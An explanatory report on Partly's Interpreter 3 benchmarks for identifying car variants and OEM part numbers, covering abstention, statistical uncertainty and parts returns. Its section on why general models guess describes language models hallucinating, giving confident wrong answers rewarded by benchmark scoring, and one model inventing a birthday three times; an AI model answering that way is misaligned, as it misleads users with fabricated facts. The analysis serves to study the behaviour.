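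Even when the specific vehicle is known, manufacturers' electronic catalogues often list several parts that could fit it, according to Partly's *Part Variants Disambiguator*. For example, the car might have a chrome bumper or a plain one, and the catalogue may not record which part goes with which. Partly's experts add the missing conditions to the parts so its software can filter them.

Build sheets have a different weakness because they don't record changes made after a car leaves the factory. Suppose the second RAV4, the one with the plain bumper, has a minor crash, and the owner asks for parking sensors during the repair. The shop fits a bumper from a better-equipped car, but the build sheet still describes the plain one. After another crash, an estimator who relies on the sheet orders a cover without holes for the sensors.

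The VIN does not show this. Under the US rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, even a business that alters a vehicle before its first sale keeps the original manufacturer's VIN. NHTSA has a public register of businesses that adapt vehicles for people with disabilities, but an estimator can't learn from a list of businesses what one of them did to a particular car. Someone has to inspect the car, or at least a good photo of it.

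### How much missing data could explain

In a test of 250 cars, Fable 5.2 identified about 50 (4 in 20) and Interpreter identified about 238 (19 in 20). Interpreter passed the remaining dozen or so to a person.

Missing build data could account for nearly all of this difference. Suppose a model decodes every VIN perfectly but is left with five equally likely variants for each car. If it picks at random, it will be right for one car in five, which is Fable 5.2's score. With ten candidates per car, it would be right for one in ten. The same score could arise if the VIN settled the variant for a fifth of the cars and the model gave no answer for the rest. In both situations, a model much better at reasoning would do little better, because the build data it needs is in a database it cannot open.

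However, the general models may have missed information that was available to them. Capital One's *VIN Build Sheets* describes how to get build sheets for certain vehicle models online, and NHTSA publishes manufacturers' VIN filings, such as Subaru's. An AI model might not find these sources, might find a web form it cannot fill in, or might gather the right facts and draw the wrong conclusion. A score of 4 in 20 does not show how often each of these happened.

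The score is also hard to judge because Partly has not published what it counted as a variant. If a variant meant only the trim, engine and transmission, a model could read the Legacy's variant from its VIN, and 4 in 20 would look poor for cars like that. If it meant every option that affects a part, identifying even 4 in 20 from a VIN and the web would be impressive.

Goodson estimated hundreds of millions of configurations, while Partly's November figure for Interpreter was "more than 1 million". The smaller number may cover fewer cars, or Partly may be grouping similar cars together. In its standard for service and mechanical parts, Partly describes vehicle definitions as approximations of real vehicles, which it refines by adding further properties.

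Partly has not said who decided on the right answers either. If they came from its licensed catalogue, Interpreter was looking up answers in the source of the answer key. Its score would then show that it can reliably find the right entry, which is useful, but any mistake in the catalogue would count as a correct answer, and so would the plain bumper on the altered RAV4. If somebody had inspected each car, the score would be stronger evidence that Interpreter was right about the cars themselves. The answer key cannot simply have been the expert reviewers' first choices, since Partly counted 18 of those as wrong.

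The results also don't show what Fable 5.2 did with the other 16 cars in 20. It may have named the wrong variant, declined to answer, or done some of each. The difference would matter a great deal to a shop, because a refusal only sends the estimator to look up the answer elsewhere. For the two RAV4s, a model that had only the VINs should decline, but that would count as a failure in a score based on correct names.

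### Where a general model could get build data

Several companies sell the information that VINs omit. A developer could connect a general model to one company's data through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another.

The detail in a VIN description depends on the level of service. J.D. Power's *CVD Integration Guide* (2025) describes three licences for the company's VIN descriptions. The standard licence provides a basic description from catalogue data, which might add little to NHTSA's free data. The premium licence adds verified records, some of them from J.D. Power's own VIN data. Only the top licence, Premium Plus, includes records checked against manufacturers' build data.

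Other services come closer to providing the detail needed in the RAV4 example. J.D. Power's *Feature Exchange* lists the features and driver-assistance systems the manufacturer built into a particular car, using the same names across all makes. J.D. Power designed it for work such as ordering parts and calibrating sensors. S&P Global's *VINtelligence VIN Specific* gives the trim, colour and driver-assistance equipment for each full 17-character VIN.

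Access to Infomedia's *VIN API* is more restricted. It supplies manufacturer-verified build information to carmakers, dealers and authorised partners. An AI company would presumably have to become an authorised partner or work through a customer that already is one.

Some carmakers sell the data themselves. Tesla provides a car's options and its specifications as recorded at the time of sale, and charges $0.10 for each successful specifications request. If every carmaker charged the same, looking up all 250 cars in Partly's test would cost only $25, but a developer would have to make separate arrangements with each carmaker.

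If Fable 5.2 identified 17 or 18 cars in 20 with such a service, up from 4, it would be hard to argue that identifying cars takes a model trained on repair. A smaller rise would be harder to interpret, because a list of features is not a parts catalogue. The list may show that a RAV4 has parking sensors but not which version it has of a bracket that changed between March and April. To identify the bracket, the model would need a catalogue that gives the production date or sequential number at which the bracket changed.

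## Naming no wrong car: when the model hands the job to a person

Interpreter 3 named the exact variant of about 238 of the 250 cars in Partly's test, with no errors, and handed the other dozen or so to a person. Expert reviewers' first pick was wrong for 18 of the 250 cars, and they took more than twice as long as the model. Interpreter avoided errors partly because it could decline to name a car, which researchers call abstention.

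### Trading answers for accuracy

Describing a model that can abstain takes two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Interpreter's coverage was about 95% and its selective error was zero.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines coverage and selective error using two functions. The function f picks an answer for each case, and g equals 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average of g over all cases. Selective error is the average of g times the error, divided by coverage, so wrong answers that the system withholds don't count.

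In many systems, g depends on confidence, the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Suppose a model estimates this accurately and has to identify 100 cars. Its confidence is 99% for 60 cars, 90% for 20, 70% for 10 and 40% for the last 10. The results depend on the minimum confidence at which it answers.

| Minimum confidence | Cars named | Expected wrong names | Selective error |
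|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 11.6 | 11.6% |
| 50% | 90 | 5.6 | 6.2% |
| 80% | 80 | 2.6 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 60 | 0.6 | 1.0% |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% avoids two wrong names, but the model also gives up 18 right ones.

The best confidence threshold depends on how much a wrong name costs compared with a hand-over. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for rejecting cases and how the error rate depends on it. If a wrong name costs w and a hand-over costs h, answering with confidence p has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w. The model should answer only when this is less than h, so p must be above 1 − h/w. The threshold is 90% if a wrong name costs ten times as much as a hand-over, and 99% if it costs 100 times as much.

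A shop may not know these costs. It can instead set the highest error rate it will accept and ask for as many answers as possible within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts this approach with the cost-based one. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a method for doing this with a trained neural network. The user sets the limit, and the system rejects enough cases to stay within it with high probability.

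Partly's model card for an earlier version of Interpreter mentions confidence scores for the parts the model recommends. Partly has not said what rule version 3 uses to hand a car to a person, or whether the company set that rule before running the test. The timing matters, because anyone who has already seen the results can find a threshold that excludes every mistake.

Zero errors would mean little if the system answered few cases, because a system that rejects every case never makes a mistake, as El-Yaniv and Wiener point out. To guarantee zero errors while still answering a useful share of cases, they have the system answer only when every rule that fits the training examples gives the same answer. If the number of possible rules is finite, the share of rejected cases shrinks as the training examples increase. They prove that there is no general guarantee on the share of cases answered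 when the number of rules is infinite, and in the worst case the system has to reject everything.

A similar approach would suit cars, with a system naming a variant only when its records rule out all the others. It would decline to identify the two RAV4s' variants if it had only their VINs, but would name both if it had their build sheets. Interpreter's combination of high coverage and no errors may therefore come more from good records than from judging its own confidence well.

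### What 238 right answers show

A model can make no mistakes in a test and still make some in use. If Interpreter's true error rate were p, its chance of getting 238 names right in a row would be (1 − p)²³⁸. A model that names 1% of cars wrongly would therefore still pass this test about 9% of the time. The chance drops to 5% at an error rate of about 1.3%, so the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true error rate up to about 1.3%.

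By the statistical rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate after n cases without an error is about 3/n. Here that is 3/238, or about 1.3%, so a shop where Interpreter names 1,000 cars a year could still get as many as 13 wrong names. To lower the limit to 0.1%, Partly would need about 3,000 named cars without a mistake.

The rule accounts only for chance. It assumes that the 250 cars resemble the others Interpreter will be used on and that the answer key is correct.

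### Interpreter and the expert reviewers

If the reviewers gave an answer for every car, they were right about 232 times, six fewer than Interpreter. Even that lead is uncertain, because Interpreter's "19 of every 20" is rounded and could mean anywhere from 232 to 243 cars. The main difference is that the reviewers gave 18 wrong answers and Interpreter gave none. The reviewers' measured error rate was 7.2%. Allowing for chance, their true rate was probably between 5% and 11%, well above Interpreter's upper limit of 1.3%.

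How much this difference matters depends on how bad a wrong name is compared with a hand-over. The table counts each hand-over as 1 and adds a penalty for each wrong name. People may also misidentify the cars handed to them, so the table includes a case where they get half of the 12 wrong.

| Cost of a wrong name | Interpreter, with people right on all 12 | Interpreter, with people wrong on 6 of the 12 | Reviewers alone |
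|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 10 | 12 | 72 | 180 |

The reviewers do better only in the first row, where a hand-over counts as twice as bad as a mistake. In a body shop, a mistake is usually worse than a hand-over, because a wrong variant can hold up the whole repair.

The table also favors the reviewers, because it includes a person's time on the 12 cars Interpreter hands over but not the reviewers' time on all 250. If a reviewer needs two minutes per car, the whole set takes 500 minutes of human work, compared with 24 minutes for the 12. Even if those 12 cars took five times as long as usual, the total would be only two hours. An estimator who checks every name the model gives would save much less time.

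The 12 cars are probably harder than average, because their records may be incomplete or may fit several variants equally well. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* describes a similar division of work in medicine, where an algorithm handles the easy cases and a clinician takes the difficult ones. The clinician's error rate can then rise without any loss of skill, because the easy cases are gone. At their average error rate of 7.2%, the reviewers would get about one of the 12 cars wrong, but on cars like these they might get several wrong.

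Even so, a person can make at most 12 mistakes on 12 cars, and the reviewers made 18. If Interpreter also made mistakes at its upper limit of 1.3%, that would add about three, for a total of 15. On a set of cars like this one, the model and a person together would probably make fewer mistakes than the reviewers alone, even if the person got every hard car wrong.

Partly could measure the benefit of using Interpreter first by checking which cars the reviewers misidentified. If 12 of their 18 mistakes were on the cars Interpreter handed to a person, they made six on the other 238, an error rate of 2.5%, and using Interpreter first would have prevented those six. If all 18 were on cars Interpreter named correctly, it would have prevented all of them.

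Partly's phrase "first pick" suggests that the reviewers could choose again, but Partly has not published their final score or said whether they could decline to pick. An estimator who is unsure can walk over to the car or call a dealer. If the reviewers could have set aside their 12 most doubtful cars, they might have avoided many of their mistakes. The comparison would be fairer if both sides had that option.

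### Why general models guess

General models often answer without a good basis. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two stages of training and defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns the patterns in a huge amount of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's. Kalai and colleagues show that for facts of this kind, the error rate of a model fresh from pretraining should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

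The options on an individual car, like a person's birthday, can't be inferred from other cases. Reading about other RAV4s won't establish whether this one has parking sensors, and for most cars the web probably doesn't record the answer even once.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while declining earns none. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one could give partial credit.

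A car identification test that counts only correct names also rewards guessing, because even random guesses are sometimes right and a refusal never scores.

Human ratings used in training can add to the problem. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so training on their ratings can reward convincing but made-up answers. However, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models estimate their own accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If that also holds for cars, a general model could decline to identify a car when it is likely to be wrong, provided its training or instructions encouraged it to.

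Web search reduces hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. The general models in Partly's test would have had that incentive to guess each time they searched for a build sheet and found none.

### How often current models decline

The tendency to guess now varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall from a benchmarking firm, reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. A model can lower this rate by declining to answer. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both included in Partly's comparison.

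Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the Fable 5.2 that Partly tested, guessed far more often than Carbon. It had the highest accuracy, with 68% of its answers right, and a net score of 46. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so about 22% of its answers were wrong, and it declined or partly answered only about 10% of questions. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three. Carbon's net score was eight points higher, at 54, with about 59% of its answers right and 5% wrong.

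If Fable 5.2 guessed at the same rate on cars, it would have named the wrong variant for nearly 140 of the 200 cars it failed to identify. At Argon's rate, the number would be eight. These estimates are rough at best, because recalling facts is different from searching the web for one car.

The hallucination rate of Google's models has fallen a great deal in a year. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the first version of the test, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, but this can explain little of the fall, because the rate ignores questions that a model gets right.

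Other developers' models have not all moved the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5's hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, while its overall result on the benchmark improved by seven points. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. The paper suggests that models that have less knowledge but can detect its limits may suit work with external tools, because they can pass a question to the right tool, which is close to what a parts system needs.

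HalluHard, a test from early 2026, is closer to Partly's set-up because some of the models could search the web. It used 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and 30% with it. That model is older than any in Partly's comparison.

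Search mostly helped that model cite sources that exist. On the research questions, errors where the source didn't exist fell from 38.6% to 7%. Errors where the source didn't support the claim fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, which is still a lot. The equivalent mistake with a car would be to find a real page about the RAV4 and conclude from it that a particular RAV4 has sensors in its bumper.

### Whether the other models could decline

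Partly has not said whether it told the general models that they could hand a car to a person. One small clue is that even Argon, the most accurate of them, missed 37% of the part numbers in the parts test, according to Partly. This is surprising for a model that so rarely guesses on Artificial Analysis's test. The instructions may have required an answer, or Partly may have counted a missing answer as a wrong one. Argon may also have found a plausible but incorrect number on the web, with nothing to show that it was wrong.

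Kalai and colleagues propose removing the ambiguity by stating the required confidence in the question itself, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% sure. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. At 90% the penalty is nine points, so answering raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 90% sure.

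Under this scoring, Interpreter would get 238 points and the reviewers 232 − (18 × 9) = 70, so Interpreter's lead of six right answers becomes a lead of 168 points. Fable 5.2 would get 50 points if it had declined all 200 cars it could not identify, and −1,750 if it had guessed at all of them. The published score of 4 in 20 fits either case. But Fable 5.2 and the reviewers may not have known that a wrong name would lose points, so they might have answered differently under these rules.

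To compare the models and reviewers properly, Partly could give them all the same instruction and publish how many cars each one got right, got wrong or declined to name. The instruction alone might not stop some models from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an older model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

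## The exact part: from one part number to a complete order

Once a shop knows which car it has, the estimator needs a part number for every part on the repair plan. Partly tested the models on 257 parts. Interpreter 3's first answer was the exact OEM part for 75% of them, compared with 63% for Gemini 4 Argon, 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 50% for Claude Fable 5.2. Interpreter 3 missed a quarter of the parts even though it has a licensed catalogue and can identify 19 cars in 20. Finding a part number takes several more steps after identifying the car, and a mistake at any of them leads to the wrong part.

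### From a diagram to a part number

Manufacturers' electronic catalogues contain diagrams of each area of the car with its pieces pulled apart. To identify the part type, the estimator opens the diagram for the rear bumper, for example, and picks out the cover, the painted outer skin. Toyota gives each type a five-digit part name code, such as 52159 for a rear bumper cover. Ford uses what it calls basic numbers, which Infomedia describes as the same idea in principle.

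Knowing the type of part is not enough to order it, because one model of car can take several versions. For example, an online parts shop's page, *Rear Bumper & Bumper Stay fit your 2013 Toyota Camry NAP*, lists three rear bumper covers.

| Part number | Trim and market |
|---|---|
| 52159-06961 | LE, N and XLE |
| 52159-06962 | XLE, Korean specification |
| 52159-06963 | SE |

The trims and the market are fitment conditions, the facts about a car that determine whether a part fits it. If the car is an SE, the estimator can order 52159-06963. For an XLE, the estimator also has to know whether Toyota built the car to the Korean specification. Other parts have far more versions, and Partly says the correct brake pads could be one of hundreds.

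Sometimes the correct part number depends on the car's equipment. North Park Toyota's *Bumper Cover*, a listing for 2023–2025 cars, offers cover 52159-47951 for cars "with panoramic view". The dealer also sells 52159-47947 for cars from the same years without it. A model that finds only one of these pages could give a real Toyota part number for the right years that is still wrong for the car. According to both listings, the shop can't reuse some related pieces, including the parking sensor retainers, so a complete order has to include new ones.

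Production dates can be fitment conditions too. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) requires manufacturers to give independent repairers access to a machine-readable parts database. The database must include VINs, part numbers, part names, fitting attributes and the dates between which each entry is valid. If authorised dealers can see changes made to individual cars after production, the updates for independent repairers must include them too.

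Fitment conditions help explain why the general models did much better on parts than on cars. None of them identified more than 4 cars in 20, yet Argon found 63% of the parts. A model choosing a Camry bumper cover needs to know the trim and market, but not the engine or seats. If the cars in the parts test were about as hard to identify as those in the vehicle test, Argon must have found at least 54% of the parts for cars it couldn't identify, even if it found every part for the fifth it could.

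The same calculation shows that most of the parts Interpreter missed were on cars it had identified. Even if it missed every part on the one car in 20 it could not identify, it must also have missed about a fifth of the parts on the rest. The catalogue entries for some of those parts may have lacked fitment conditions, or Interpreter may have misread the question and looked up the wrong part. It may also have given a part number that would have worked but did not match the answer key.

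### Retired numbers and assemblies

A correct part number can go out of date. The page *Toyota 52159-33907 Rear Bumper Cover* shows a simple supersession, in which 52159-AA902 replaces a cover for the 1999–2001 Camry. *Superseding Parts Overview*, from the parts-management software company PTC, also allows one number to replace several, several to replace one, or several to replace several. A company with four numbers for the same bolt, for example, might keep one and retire the other three.

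A replacement part may itself be replaced later. PTC's *Part Relationships* calls this sequence a supersession chain. A model has to follow the chain to the end, or it will give an outdated part number.

Partly gives the example of a rear bumper cover for a 2013 Toyota Camry. The car's build sheet lists part 5215933330B0, which is not one of the three numbers in the online shop's list. Toyota has since discontinued that part and split it into three, the cover and an insulator for each side. Repairers commonly buy one part from such a group and miss the others, then have to place a second order. Interpreter is designed to detect the replacement and list all three parts.

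Assemblies are another difficulty, because a shop can buy them whole or in pieces. Partly's example is a Toyota wing mirror, which consists of a mirror sub-assembly, a side turn signal, an outer cover and a lower cover. If only the outer cover is scratched, the shop may need just that piece. If the damage goes deeper, it may want the whole mirror. Suppliers also differ in which pieces they sell separately.

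Either the cover or the complete assembly would fix the scratched mirror, although the assembly would probably cost more. An old part number can also work for ordering. OEConnection's *VIN Scrubbing* explains how the company's ordering tool, CollisionLink, checks part numbers and accounts for those that have been replaced by newer ones. In its example, the tool accepts a 2012 car's original hood number as valid.

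Price can also change the best choice. In another of Partly's examples, a used door looked $136 cheaper than a new one from the manufacturer. Interpreter estimated the cost of painting each door to match the car and recommended the new one. Partly also has a program, PerfectPart, for choosing between possible orders. Users can ask it for the lowest cost, the fastest delivery or the highest margin, which could mean three different orders for the same damage.

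Partly's test asked for the exact OEM part. That excludes the used door but does not specify whether a model should name the whole mirror or just its cover. If the answer key was based on what the shop bought, a model could lose the point for naming a mirror that would have fitted. It would get the same score for naming a mirror for the wrong side of the car, which would be useless.

Interpreter's 75% may therefore understate how many of its answers a shop could have used, and the general models' scores may do the same. Old part numbers stay on the web for years, so a model that relies on web search is probably more likely to give a superseded number that a dealer could still recognise. If so, counting those answers as right would narrow Interpreter's lead.

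### First answers and speed

First-answer accuracy gives no credit for a correct second answer. If a model can't tell whether a Toyota has the panoramic camera system, it could list both bumper covers and explain the difference, and the estimator would only have to look for the cameras. That answer would be helpful, but it would count as correct only if the right cover came first. Scoring the first three answers would show how often the models included the right part among a few options.

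Interpreter was also faster, typically taking 36 seconds per job compared with 67 for Argon, which saved about 52 minutes over 100 parts. Its accuracy could save a shop much more time. Each wrong part takes up at least 30 minutes of staff time, according to Lobsiger in *Parts Don't Have to be a Pain Point*. Over 100 parts, Argon would give 12 more wrong numbers than Interpreter. If the shop ordered all 12 wrong parts, fixing the mistakes would take at least six hours. If estimators caught four out of five wrong numbers before ordering, Argon's extra mistakes would still take at least 72 minutes to fix.

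### How certain the 12-point lead is

On 257 parts, Interpreter got about 193 right and Argon about 162. The standard error measures how much a score tends to vary by chance from one set of parts to another. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 2.7 percentage points for Interpreter and 3.0 for Argon.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to compare two models using these errors. The simplest method is to square the two standard errors, add the squares and take the square root, which here gives a standard error of 4.0 points for the difference. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of about eight points at 95% confidence, so Interpreter's true lead over Argon is probably between 4 and 20 points. The other comparisons use the same method.

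| Comparison | Lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter 3 over Gemini 4 Argon | 12 | 4 to 20 |
| Interpreter 3 over GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 5 to 21 |
| Interpreter 3 over Claude Fable 5.2 | 25 | 17 to 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon over GPT-6 Astra | 1 | −7 to 9 |

Interpreter is very likely better than Argon at this task, but the test does not show precisely by how much. Argon and GPT-6 Astra could easily have finished in the opposite order.

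These intervals are calculated as if each model had answered its own random set of parts. If they all answered the same 257, Partly could compare them part by part, which is called pairing. The difference between two models' scores depends only on the parts that one found and the other missed.

If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, Interpreter would have found about 71 parts that Argon missed, and Argon about 40 that Interpreter missed. Interpreter's lead would be 31 parts, or 12 points, and the interval would stay at about 4 to 20. If the numbers were 41 and 10 instead, the lead would still be 12 points, but the interval would shrink to about 7 to 17 because the models would disagree less often.

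Miller expects pairing to help in most comparisons, since the same questions tend to be hard even for unrelated models. Pairing might help less here because Interpreter could use the catalogue and Argon had to search the web, so a part that is hard to find online might be easy for Interpreter.

Taking several parts from the same car would have the opposite effect. A model that gets the trim wrong may choose the wrong bumper, grille and headlight, so we learn less from those three results than from results on three different cars. Miller recommends treating related questions as a cluster. In his examples with Anthropic models, this made the standard error 10% larger on one test and about three times as large on another.

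Partly has not said how many cars the 257 parts came from. As an extreme case, suppose they came from the 100 repair jobs and every part in a job produced the same result. The test would then contain only about 100 independent results, and the interval for Interpreter's lead over Argon would run from −1 to 25 points. Both models were tested on the same parts, so their results may be correlated, which would narrow the interval. With a correlation of 0.5, it would run from about 3 to 21 points.

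Partly also compared Interpreter with six models, which makes it more likely that at least one large lead arose by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues that rankings of several models should account for both pairing and the number of comparisons. One common correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the comparisons. With six comparisons, and assuming the parts are independent, the interval for the lead over Argon widens to about 1 to 23 points, which only just excludes zero.

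### From one part to a whole order

A repair usually needs more than one part. If a model finds each part with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all n parts right with probability pⁿ. The table gives pⁿ for Interpreter's score, Argon's score and a much higher one.

| Parts in the order | All right at 75% per part | All right at 63% | All right at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 63% | 99% |
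| 3 | 42% | 25% | 97% |
| 5 | 24% | 10% | 95% |
| 10 | 6% | 1% | 90% |

On a ten-part job, Interpreter would get the whole order right first time in about 6% of cases and Argon in about 1%, a nearly sixfold difference. Someone would still need to check either model's orders before they went to suppliers. Interpreter would leave an average of two or three wrong part numbers for the estimator to find, and Argon three or four.

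Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If Interpreter tended to get every part right on some cars and every part wrong on others, more of its orders would be perfect, up to 75% in the extreme case. A shop would much prefer that pattern, particularly if the model could identify the cars it was likely to get wrong and pass them to a person.

The 257 parts may also be harder than those in an ordinary repair. Partly has not explained how it chose them, but testers have good reason to pick difficult parts, because models' scores differ little on easy ones. If these parts are harder, the scores would understate the models' accuracy on everyday orders.

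### Orders with an estimator's help

Partly's June 2026 test suggests that ordinary orders can be far more accurate than the results in the table when a person uses the model. Spamers measured what he called historic accuracy, the share of completed repair jobs in which the order had the correct parts and left out nothing necessary. An estimator using Interpreter reached 98.8%, compared with 92.1% using current tools. In 1,000 jobs, that would mean 12 faulty orders instead of 79.

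This is consistent with the 75% in November, which was the model's score on its first answer for one part, before any estimator could correct it. The June jobs also involved only small or medium damage, so they probably needed fewer parts than a heavy collision would.

But the estimator's help may not explain all of the difference. If a typical order in June had three parts, the estimator and Interpreter together had to get 99.6% of the parts right to get 98.8% of orders completely right. If Interpreter's first answer had been wrong for a quarter of those parts, estimators would have needed to catch more than 98% of its mistakes, which seems a lot to expect in everyday work. More likely, the June parts were easier, so Interpreter made fewer mistakes on them even though it was an earlier version.

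By the same calculation, if each order had three parts, the 92.1% of orders that estimators got right with current tools would mean they chose 97.3% of parts correctly. They already made few mistakes, and Interpreter helped remove most of them.

Interpreter's Last Exam, the June test without an estimator, used general models as a reference point. Partly says they scored in the single digits on their own. The test's score is F1, which combines precision (the share of listed parts that are right) and recall (the share of necessary parts that are listed). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

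Suppose a repair needs ten parts and three models each write a list.

| Parts listed | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 75% | 60% | 67% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% | 90% | 95% |

The first two lists have the same F1, but a shop might strongly prefer one to the other, because the first leaves out four parts and the second includes ten that the shop would have to send back. The third list is nearly perfect and gets a high F1, but as a final order it would fail the historic accuracy test because one part is missing. The 98.8% comes from that test, which is stricter on each job than F1, so the two scores are not comparable.

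### Wrong parts and returns in shops

Partly's October 2025 white paper reported that shops using its products had 2.4 times fewer wrong parts and 2.7 times fewer supplements for additional parts. It also reported that they managed collision orders in a ninth of the time and priced service jobs 25 times faster. These results came from more than 100,000 jobs. The company mainly compared past performance data with traditional manual work, but also watched and timed parts interpreters.

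With so many jobs, chance should not be a serious problem, but the comparison is hard to interpret because shops adopting Interpreter also got new ordering software. Sending orders directly to suppliers saves time even if the choice of parts stays the same. Shops that buy new software may also be trying to improve in other ways. Partly could separate these effects by giving some shops the ordering software first and adding Interpreter later.

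Partly's *For Bodyshops* uses the same 2.4 figure for returns. It also reports a 20% cut in key-to-key time, which is the time from when the customer hands over the car to when they get it back.

Wrong parts are only one cause of returns. In *Anderson on the Hidden Cost of Parts Returns*, the consultant and former shop owner Mike Anderson lists several others. A shop may order a part it turns out not to need, lose a part and order it again, or receive an aftermarket part that doesn't fit. Sometimes the insurer decides that the car is not worth repairing. If wrong parts caused half of all returns, cutting them by a factor of 2.4 would reduce total returns by a factor of only 1.4. Total returns would also fall by a factor of 2.4 only if Partly's products reduced the other causes as well, or if wrong parts accounted for nearly all returns.

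Anderson has held more than 40 workshops with wholesale parts managers. At one of them, the managers agreed that a return rate below 4% was among the best a shop could achieve, excluding old parts sent back for rebuilding. Some managers had customers who returned 15% to 20% of the parts they ordered. These figures are managers' impressions, not a survey, but they suggest that the benefit of a better parts system varies greatly between shops. If returns fell by a factor of 2.4, a shop that ordered 1,000 parts a month would have about 88 fewer returns a month if it had been returning 15% of them, and about 23 fewer if it had been returning 4%.

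Lobsiger estimates that a shop with three returned parts a day spends 31.5 hours a month dealing with them. Cutting returns by a factor of 2.4 would save roughly 18 of those hours. Lobsiger blames most returns on the shops themselves, so there is plenty they could improve, though some of that requires better habits more than better part numbers. Anderson recommends taking the damaged area apart completely before ordering, to avoid unnecessary parts, and using build data. A shop that already does both would have less to gain from Interpreter.

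Estimators using current tools got 92.1% of whole orders right in Partly's June test, which is high given the return rates. If one of the best shops returned 4% of its parts, and returns were independent, a ten-part order would have no returns only about two-thirds of the time, and a two-part order would have none 92% of the time. The June result may be this high because many of the orders had only about two parts, or because many returns have nothing to do with choosing the wrong part.

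Partly's own results are also hard to reconcile. In the June test, faulty orders fell from 7.9% to 1.2%, a factor of 6.6, whereas in the shop data wrong parts fell by a factor of 2.4 and supplements by a factor of 2.7. Improvements to Interpreter between the two sets of results may explain part of the difference. Damage severity probably matters too, because the June test left out heavy collisions, where an order can match everything visible from outside and still need a supplement.

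## Work missing from a repair plan: what counts as a correct suggestion

An estimator can get every part number right and still leave work out of the repair plan. Partly's third test looked for such omissions in 100 repair jobs from a US shop. Of the additions Interpreter 3 suggested, 37% matched work the shop later added, compared with 17% for Gemini 4 Argon, 15% for GPT-6 Astra and 12% for Claude Fable 5.2. Partly also says that Interpreter made fewer than half as many wrong suggestions and typically took 25 seconds per job, less than any general model it tested.

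These scores are much lower than the ones for parts, partly because the right answer is harder to establish. An evaluator can check in a catalogue which bumper fits a car, but has no similar reference for what a particular estimator forgot.

### Why plans are incomplete

Some damage is hidden when the estimator writes the plan. A shop working from photos probably can't tell whether a damaged bumper needs only a new cover or also repairs to the mounts behind it, according to Checkbook's *Avoiding a Big Dent in Your Wallet When Paying for Auto Bodywork*. Inside Edition's *Are Some Insurance Companies Using 'Photo Estimates' to Low-Ball Vehicle Damage?* describes a car whose repairs the insurer Allstate first estimated at about $1,700. After a body shop owner saw the damage, Allstate agreed to pay $11,667. Hidden damage may not explain the whole difference, since an insurer also has a reason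 to start low.

Other omissions happen because one operation requires several more. Removing a rear quarter panel (the body panel around the rear wheel) from a 2023 Ford Escape also requires disconnecting power to the airbag system and taking off the rear bumper and some roof trim. This example comes from OEC's *Repair Planning Field Report V4*, which surveyed 307 people at 213 repair facilities using the company's planning software. When they researched a repair, 77% found operations they would otherwise have missed. The most common were removal and installation steps like those on the Escape, followed by calibrations and single-use parts.

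Many shops don't do this research on every job. OEC cites surveys by the consultancy Collision Advice in which 52% of repairers in 2020 said they used manufacturers' procedures most or all of the time, a share that later rose to 61%.

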